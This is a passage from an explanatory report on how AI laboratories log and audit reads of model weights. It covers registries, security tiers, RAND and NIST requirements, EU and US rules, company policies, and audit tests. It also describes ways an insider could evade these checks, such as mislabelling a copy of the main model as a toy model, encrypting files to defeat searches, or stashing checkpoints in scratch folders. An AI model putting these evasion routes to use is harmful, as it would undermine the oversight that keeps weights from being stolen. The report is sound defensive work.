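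Noise is a better objection because people have to check the reads that get flagged. If 2% of 4,000 daily checkpoint loads looked odd enough to check and each check took 15 minutes, reviewers would need 20 hours a day, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. That is a reason to review fewer reads, but the laboratory can still log them all.

Researchers also worry that security will slow them down. Logging a file open takes very little time, but asking for approval can take an afternoon, and moving to an isolated room can change how somebody works. RAND's SL3 would let at most 100 people run their own code on weights with limited output, and at most 50 use an isolated network with direct access. At the example laboratory, where 200 people can read the weights, some would lose the access they have now. A laboratory can, however, log a research checkpoint as closely as production weights and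 still let the whole team open it.

The most serious objection is that staff will work around the system. If registering a checkpoint means filling in a ten-minute form, somebody will save it under an inconspicuous name in a scratch folder instead, and the laboratory will know less than before. The remedy is to make registration the easiest option. Software can register each checkpoint as it saves it, and the laboratory can reserve its fastest storage for registered files. A laboratory that can't make registration nearly effortless should probably start with its most capable models and expand from there.

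### How a laboratory can know what it has

Logging depends on knowing which files are models. A registry is a list of every artifact, where it came from and who is responsible for it. The entry for Ortiz's adapter might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | `adapter-0417` |
| Content hash | 8be2 |
| Parents | An open 8-billion-parameter model and the dataset `restricted-bio-3` |
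| Created by | Job 91544, for `jortiz` |
| Tier | 1, because of the dataset |
| Location | `lab-research/adapters/0417` |
| Expires | January 31, 2027 |

The content hash stays the same if somebody renames or moves the file. A program that hashes `old-plots.bin` in a scratch folder can therefore identify it as the adapter. If a copy of an openly available model matches the published hash, nobody has altered it, and the laboratory can safely give it less attention.

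A hash only finds exact copies. To find compressed or otherwise changed copies, the registry needs lineage, a record of which models and data each artifact came from. The software that compresses or fine-tunes a model can record this automatically because it has to open the original model first.

Software can also use lineage to label artifacts when they are created. Under a simple rule, a new artifact gets the strictest tier of any of its parents, including its training data. Ortiz's adapter has a public base model but a hazardous dataset, so it starts in the top tier despite its size. But if a laboratory uses its main model to generate training data for hundreds of harmless small models, all of them would inherit the top tier. Researchers need a quick way to lower a label, with a second person's agreement and a recorded reason, such as a test result.

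Expiry dates keep the list manageable. If researchers make 50 working copies a week and delete none, the laboratory has 2,600 after a year. If each copy expires after 30 days unless renewed, it has about 210 at any time. The log entries and the registry entry should outlast the copy. Copies under a legal hold must not expire.

Some copies will escape the registry anyway. OpenAI's discovery of another checkpoint six days after it reported shutting down a family of models shows how easily this happens. At SL2, RAND calls for either a mechanism that prevents unauthorised copies or regular searches for them. Such a search has several parts:

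- It compares the hashes of files in buckets, on shared file systems and on machines' own disks with the registry.
- It looks for common model formats, which usually begin with a list of the tables of numbers inside. A search for large files alone would miss adapters.
- It compares a few thousand numbers from an unknown model with the same places in registered ones. Rounding to four bits changes each number only a little, so a compressed copy should still resemble its parent.

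Encryption defeats all three. If a large encrypted file has no registry entry, somebody should ask its owner what it is, though such a file isn't proof of anything.

A watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model can help trace a copy after it has left the laboratory. Brown and colleagues found that watermarks require few resources and are reasonably robust, so the laboratory could put a different one in each research team's copy.

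### Three tiers for the example laboratory

The laboratory could divide its artifacts like this:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What belongs here | The main model, its late checkpoints, versions without safety training and compressed copies; anything with hazardous training data | Weaker research models, early checkpoints, activations, interpretability tools | Toy models and unaltered copies of open models |
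| What it logs | Every read from a bucket and every file open on the cluster, with the person, job and approval | The same, without an approval | Reads from buckets |
| How long it keeps the log | 30 months | 12 months | 90 days |
| What reviewers do | Check any read without an approval the same day, and a random sample of the others | Look at each person's weekly totals and at transfers to unapproved destinations | Search the log only in an investigation, and check a sample of labels each month |

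A model trained to misbehave goes into the tier that matches its capability. Unevaluated checkpoints from a large training run start in tier 1 and can move down after testing.

Suppose 300 of the 4,000 daily loads involve tier 1, and 2% of those 300 have no matching approval. Reviewers then have six reads to check, which takes an hour and a half instead of 20 hours. Tiers 1 and 2 produce almost the same log entries, so if a tier 2 model turns out to be dangerous, reviewers already have up to a year of detailed records. The laboratory should extend the retention period for those entries the same day.

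A careful insider would try to hide something in Tier 3, for example by labelling a copy of the main model as a toy model. Software can catch the crudest attempts by comparing the label with the file's size and parent checkpoints. The monthly label check is meant to catch the rest, and it should include some adapters because an adapter's size doesn't show whether its label is correct.

### Code, recipes and ideas

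Some of the most valuable results of research are algorithmic insights rather than weights. These are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method, a way of cleaning data or a trick for running models faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to cover them.

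Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Anyone who had learned of it before publication could have used it on many generations of models, but only if they had the computers, data and engineers to do so. The value of a stolen insight therefore depends much more on who has it than the value of stolen weights does.

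Insights also lack what the report calls a "size defense". An employee can explain some of the best ideas in a few sentences at a party, and no access log will record the conversation. The 20 experts who took part rated human sources as a highly feasible route for attackers at every skill level.

Read logs still help with insights that people have written down. At the third of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend labelling documents by sensitivity and basing the logging rules on those labels. The files carry the labels, so the operating system can block a copy to an unapproved place. The log tags reads that cross from one restricted project into another, and repeated copying from several projects to one destination triggers an alert. At the fourth level, the operating system also tracks copies and exports of a sensitive file, much as lineage does for weights.

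The experts disagreed about whether the security gained from the stricter measures was worth the lost productivity for a particular organisation, though neither side generally denied the other's concern. The report allows different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The example laboratory could begin with the few repositories and documents that contain a complete training recipe, and leave ordinary code alone.

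### Universities, nonprofits and outside evaluators

A university group that works only with openly available models has little reason to log who reads them. Its sensitive files may be one or two adapters or a hazardous dataset, and a short list kept by one person can serve as the registry. The group should keep those files off the department's shared cluster if it can, because accounts often stay open after students leave.

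A small nonprofit may hold a model that a developer has shared in confidence. RAND advises organisations at this level to rely on standard products, since building their own is more likely to introduce weaknesses. Its SL1 asks for a log of which account read the weights and when, and accepts a security team of one. In practice, the nonprofit could:

- keep the model in a single cloud bucket with read logging on
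- give every person a separate account
- send the log to an account that somebody outside the project controls
- set one alert, for reads from outside its own network
- delete the model when the project ends

If the model takes up 140 GB and staff load it 50 times a day, read logging costs about $3.30 a month. The single alert will miss an insider who uses an office machine, so somebody should also check the list of readers every week, which takes a few minutes with ten employees.

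Some outside evaluators who test models for a developer or a government need the weights or activations, not just the model's answers. Before a release, they usually work on development checkpoints. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that don't allow exports, reviewed session logs, and credentials that expire automatically. They make the developer responsible for the expiry, and both the developer and the evaluator responsible for the session logs. Their contractual measures also include identifying dormant evaluation accounts, which might otherwise let an intruder back in months later.

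Letting the evaluator work inside the developer's systems is usually safer than sending it a copy of the checkpoints. The evaluator needs no cluster or logging team of its own, and the developer can keep logging access to the checkpoints. But the developer can see which checkpoints the evaluator opens and which tests it runs, and might use that information to prepare a better result. The two sides could agree in advance that only the developer's security team may read those logs, and only to investigate misuse.

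The evaluator will still have research artifacts. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data and results as high, because this material can reveal a model's weaknesses and how to get around its defences. An evaluator with three employees can't watch its systems all day, but it can keep transcripts in one restricted folder, log who opens them, and delete them on the date in the contract.

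## What do standards, laws and company policies require?

RAND's 2024 benchmarks contain the most detailed requirements for logging reads of model weights, but no law makes companies follow them. Among the rules that bind AI companies, the EU's code comes closest to requiring these logs. American state laws mostly require companies to publish a security policy and follow it.

### How RAND's requirements grow

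RAND does not intend its benchmarks as a standard. Each level includes everything from the levels below it:

| Level | What the laboratory records | Who looks at the records | What protects the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Which account accessed the weights, and when | The security team, after a breach | Nothing specific |
| SL2 | Every sensitive interaction, including access to code that can reach the weights | Nobody in particular, but review must be possible | Storage that accepts new entries but no edits |
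| SL3 | Every authorised full copy as well | People who check samples, and software that looks for anomalies | Regular comparison of security software with a trusted master copy |
| SL4 | Every communication with the protected machines, and everyone who enters | Software that raises an alert for anything except a known use | Hardware that prevents edits, such as a data diode |
| SL5 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |

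An SL1 log would record that Ortiz's account read the example laboratory's main model at 02:14. It wouldn't have to record where the read came from, so an outsider with Ortiz's password could leave the same entry as Ortiz.

SL2 reduces this problem by letting people reach the weights only from the internal network or through a VPN (an encrypted connection into it). It also requires them to confirm their identity with a physical security key. RAND still doesn't list the source address among the things to record.

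SL2 also requires records that nobody can edit. This is useful even though its threat model excludes insiders, who are best placed to edit records, because an outsider who takes over an administrator's account can do the same damage. RAND tolerates untracked copies of the weights at this level but applies the logging rule to every copy, which is hard to satisfy for a copy that nobody knows about.

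At SL3, the log becomes easier to review because only 20 people can copy the weights, nobody has permanent access, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. At the example laboratory, where 200 people can read the weights, this would reduce the number of potential copiers to watch from 200 to 20. Reviewers could also check each full copy in the log against the required approval from several people.

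RAND's SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code people use to access the weights, so an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The delay also protects the log if the same code writes the entries. SL4 also includes software inside the protected environment that keeps trying to send data out. RAND includes it to test the isolation, but it would also show whether the alarms work.

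SL5 adds no requirements for logging or monitoring. It relies on isolating the weights almost completely and on never letting anyone, however trusted, work with the system alone.

### What counts as an audit record

At SL3, RAND adds the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the American security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. They derive from NIST SP 800-53, a much larger catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Control AU-3 in that catalogue lists six things that an audit record has to establish. For Ortiz's read of the main model, they might be:

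| What the record establishes | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of event | A program opened a file for reading |
| When it happened | 02:14:33 |
| Where it happened | The machine `gpu-0821` |
| Source of the event | Job 88213, submitted from 10.9.3.44 |
| Outcome | Success |
| Who and what was involved | `jortiz`; part 41 of `step-90000` |

A laboratory that follows NIST has to record where a read came from, which SL1 omits. The second revision of SP 800-171 also requires a company to be able to trace actions to individual users. A service account shared by twelve evaluators does not meet this requirement unless another record identifies who used it.

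NIST's controls have a large gap because control AU-2 lets each organisation choose which events to log. A laboratory could log logins and changes to settings but leave out reads of model weights. It would have to explain why the events it chose were adequate for investigating an incident later. A good assessor would reject that explanation, but a less careful one might see a long list of logged events and not notice that it omits weight reads, the most important event to log.

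The catalogue also lets the organisation decide how often to review the records. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires a review at least once a week. RAND's SL4 calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP's highest level. A weekly review can support an investigation, but it can't stop a copy that takes 13 minutes.

### What the SL5 Standard adds

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with frontier laboratories and government specialists, wants laboratories to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adds guidance to selected controls from NIST SP 800-53. The draft covers ten of NIST's control families, but not audit and accountability.

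This draft of SL5 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. It omits read logging, which a laboratory can turn on in an afternoon. NIST's ordinary audit controls will presumably still apply, because Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on existing government baselines, including FedRAMP's highest level.

The draft does require two specific logs. One records everything escorted visitors do in the secure areas. The other is a tamper-evident log of attestation checks, which the laboratory must run continuously to verify cryptographically that an AI chip is genuine and running authorised software.

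The main protection against theft is a physical limit on how much data can leave a "Weight Enclave", the isolated group of machines that can read the weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the laboratory needs other controls.

Another rule would do more to make the read log useful. It bans writing and running code interactively inside an enclave, and requires every program to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. Ortiz could no longer open a checkpoint in a notebook in the middle of the night. Each read would come from an approved program, so reviewers could compare the log with a list of programs and the people who signed them. Interpretability researchers would probably find this the hardest rule to work under, because they often choose what to examine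 next based on what they have just seen.

The draft also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff groups. Staff monitoring ranges from periodic checks of criminal records and accounts for the lowest group to intensive monitoring of system use for the highest. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. The gap matters because several of the leading laboratories have their headquarters in California.

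### An industry checklist

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is a broader checklist for companies that build or use AI. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives and a section on model security that includes protecting weights (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists training operations, changes to training settings and changes to code in its guidance on log records for model developers, but not reads of weights. A laboratory could log all three and still not know who had downloaded a checkpoint.

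The closest requirement, in the guidance on encryption, is for companies to log decryption and access to keys for AI data. If a laboratory encrypts its weights with a key it controls, these logs would record many reads of the weights, as the log of Amazon's key service does. A company that treats encryption and logging as separate projects might miss this connection.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission released a Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that following the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The code's security chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

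A company that signs the chapter has to define a Security Goal, which states which attackers the company intends to stop. The measures it needs depend on that goal, but ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, says they include protecting unreleased model parameters (the weights) and protecting against insiders. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer hasn't published the weights for download, so the term should cover both a research checkpoint and the model that customers use.

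The chapter also applies throughout a model's life. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the chapter's aim as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft over that whole period. A checkpoint saved partway through training therefore needs protection before anyone has decided whether to release the finished model.

Of the binding rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a read log. A template by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) for companies that follow the Code includes "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights", and a company can't monitor reads that it doesn't record. The Code's appendix on security calls for a register of every device and location that stores the weights, monitoring of access to those devices, and an alert when somebody copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage. At least every six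 months, the company has to audit which people and programs may access the weights. It can use different measures if they achieve the same purpose.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) doesn't specify what a log entry should contain or how quickly someone should review it. However, it includes a general principle that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If most laboratories start tracing every read to a person, a company that can't may find it harder to defend its practice.

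METR notes that the protections for unreleased weights exempt any model less capable than a model whose weights are already public. Whenever a developer publishes a stronger open model, the rule stops covering some older checkpoints at other companies. This is reasonable for an ordinary old model, since a thief could download something better, but less so for a model with a rare hazardous skill, which can be worse overall and still more dangerous in one respect.

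The EU's AI Office can check compliance and has been able to impose fines under the Act since August 2026. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the chapter must send the office a report on the model's risks and how the company reduces them, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company writes the report itself, so the office would probably have to ask further questions to learn whether every storage bucket has read logging on.

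Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the full Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

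That phrase covers insiders, but the law doesn't mention logs of reads. It regulates how a company describes its practices more than the practices themselves. A company might satisfy the requirement by promising "strict access controls" in its framework, without committing to record any downloads.

The promises in the framework are enforceable. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. If the example laboratory published a promise to log every read of its main model, an unlogged copy on the cluster could put it in breach of the law. A competitor that promised nothing about logs would not face that risk, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

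New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Rule | Logging of reads | Insiders | Unreleased models | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Monitoring of access to weights | Yes | Yes, unless a public model is better | The EU's AI Office |
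| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Yes, as "internal" parties | Yes | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not mentioned | As in California | As in California | A new state office and the attorney general |

The rules differ on whether a company has to report a theft of weights and how quickly. Under the EU's Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied the example laboratory's best model and sold it abroad, the laboratory might not have to report the theft in California unless it led to death or injury.

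New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours after the company determines that it has occurred. Deadlines of this kind favor laboratories that don't keep read logs, because they may never discover a theft, and then the deadline never starts. Requiring the logs would remove that advantage, but neither state does so.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. A company that searched its read logs to identify such an employee and then punished them could break the law, which is another reason for a company to limit in advance how it may use the logs.

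American trade-secret law gives companies a separate incentive to keep good records. To sue over stolen secrets, a company has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Courts don't require any particular log, but a company would have a weaker case if it couldn't say who had read its weights.

### What the companies promise

The published policies of the five large American developers differ in how much detail they give about access to weights, and none fully specifies a read log.

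The security controls for highly capable models in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include giving people only the access they need, continuous monitoring of security logs by staff on call day and night, and regular outside audits. These controls are general, so it is unclear from the framework alone whether the monitored logs include reads of research checkpoints.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, uses RAND's scale. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders. A laboratory that followed the SL2 recommendation exactly would have records that nobody could edit, but it would not need the continuous human sampling that begins at SL3.

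Meta's 2025 framework focuses more on restricting who can work with a model than on monitoring those people. If a model reaches Meta's "high" risk threshold, only a core research team may have access. At the "critical" threshold, only a small number of experts may have access, and Meta promises to protect the model against hacking and exfiltration as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That condition makes it hard for outsiders to show that Meta has broken its promise.

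xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 states a result, which is to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. An engineer who wants to take the weights to a competitor is a non-state attacker in the ordinary sense, so the goal could cover insiders. It doesn't tell a reader how xAI would detect one.

These promises are hard to compare because some describe measures, such as having staff watch logs at all hours, and others describe results. Promises about measures are easier to check. Promises about results cover more, but a company can believe it is keeping one while a theft goes unnoticed.

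### Anthropic's definition of an insider

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been more precise than most, and that precision led to a public dispute. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set a security standard called ASL-3 for models above certain danger thresholds. Anthropic committed to making those models "highly protected" against attempts to steal the weights by most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

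The policy then divided insiders into two groups by their access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insider risk, which came from people without persistent or temporary access. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insider risk, which came from people who had persistent access or could request temporary access.

By this definition, Ortiz would be a sophisticated insider simply because the job involves loading the model every morning. An accountant at the same laboratory who tried to steal the weights would be a basic one. The standard therefore covered employees who can't read the weights but not those who can, even though a laboratory most needs a read log for the second group. Stating this exclusion openly is at least honest, since stopping people with legitimate access is much harder. Because of such exclusions, a statement that a policy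 "covers insiders" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones.

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its policy because of where its models run. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from many of their data centres, so copies of the weights must be on machines there. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a corporate espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights from memory.

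Habryka thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in those data centres or trustworthy records of who physically reached the machines. Anthropic's own storage log wouldn't help much, because it would record an inference server loading the model as usual but not somebody later copying the server's memory.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Clinton later added that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

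Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made the same point at more length. He considered people with authorised access at a partner company insiders, citing CISA's definition of an insider threat. He also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He thought the main danger from models at this level came from individuals or small groups of terrorists, so the important thing was for security to keep out most opportunistic attackers.

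Habryka answered that nearly everyone would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. On that reading, the excluded group would be perhaps 50 to 100 people. Including everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at those companies had authorised access to the weights.

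The two were counting different people, because the policy's definition referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data-centre technician may have without permission to read the weights. Habryka seems right that the wording was unclear and that most readers would have understood it more narrowly. The accusation of a violation is weaker, because it depends on that wording and on an attack that Habryka also considered unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and he didn't consider Anthropic's choice very reckless.

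Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer definition in the next version. He also said the policy was probably too detailed, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most. He may be right, but outsiders could have this argument only because Anthropic had written down its definitions.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten policy in February 2026. The goals it published alongside the new policy included keeping central records of its most important AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. If those records include reads of weights, they would cover the people whom the old standard left out.

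### What an auditor could check

Few of these promises can be checked from outside. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside assessments of frontier developers mostly examine what particular models can do. Companies also hold general security certificates, but the paper found little evidence that anyone was checking their wider organisational controls or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

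A SOC 2 report, a common kind of security certificate, covers only the system that the company itself describes to the auditor. If that description includes the customer-facing service but not the research cluster, a clean report doesn't show who reads research checkpoints. A customer or regulator should therefore ask which storage buckets and clusters the audit covered.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* begins by having the auditor confirm that policies exist, including policies on audit logging for machine learning in the cloud. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't check the logs themselves. The example laboratory could have an excellent logging policy and still have one forgotten bucket where nobody had turned logging on.

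An auditor testing coverage would start by finding out where the weights are. Suppose the laboratory's registry lists 180 copies, a separate search of its storage finds 150, and 135 copies appear in both. The two lists together contain 195 copies. The search found 135 of the 180 registered copies, or 75%. If it was equally likely to find unregistered copies, the 150 copies it found are 75% of a total of 200, so about five copies are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because a copy that somebody deliberately hid from the registry is also likely to be hidden from the search.

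The most convincing test is for the auditor to read some weights and see whether the log captures it. The auditor doesn't need to take anything away, since reading one 64 MB part inside the laboratory is enough. The test should cover every route that a thief might use:

- an ordinary download and a partial one
- a copy from one bucket to another
- a pre-signed link
- a file open on the cluster, by a person and by an AI agent
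- a read from a machine's own disk by an administrator

At first, testing different ways of reading the weights matters more than running many tests. If the laboratory doesn't log copies between buckets, one test copy will reveal the gap, but 300 ordinary downloads won't. Finding random losses takes more tests. If a route loses one entry in 20, five test reads have only a 23% chance of exposing the problem, but 60 have a 95% chance. The auditor shouldn't announce the test times, or somebody could make sure that everything works that day.

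The auditor can also use each test read to check the rest of the system. They can ask the security team, without hints, to identify who made the read, from where and why. A supervised administrator can try to delete the read's log entry, which should fail. The administrator can also briefly turn off logging on a test bucket, which should set off an alarm. Finally, the auditor can recheck a sample of the alarms that reviewers have closed.

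Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models with audits of the systems around them, including access controls, logging and the protection of weights. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed for system audits. The results of system audits also stay valid longer, because logging systems change more slowly than models and the methods used to attack them. A full yearly audit, with a small set of test reads every month, would probably suit the example laboratory.

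The harder decision is who should do the audit. Internal auditors report directly to the board and can review sensitive information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm is more credible, but it would learn which reads the laboratory fails to log, and that list would help a thief. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit works with outside specialists, and different people see different levels of detail. For a read log, the specialists could run the tests at the laboratory and leave the detailed results there.

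The EU's Code requires companies to assign responsibility for checking whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. For read logging, a board could ask for three figures: the share of known copies of the weights with logging on, the share of test reads that appeared in the log, and the share of test reads that the security team could trace to a person.

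Even a thorough audit can't check everything. An auditor at the example laboratory can't see what a cloud company's technicians do with the company's machines, and would have to rely on the cloud company's own auditors. Test reads also show only how the log works at the time of the test. If the laboratory turned on logging for a bucket in June, an audit in December can't establish who read the weights there in May.
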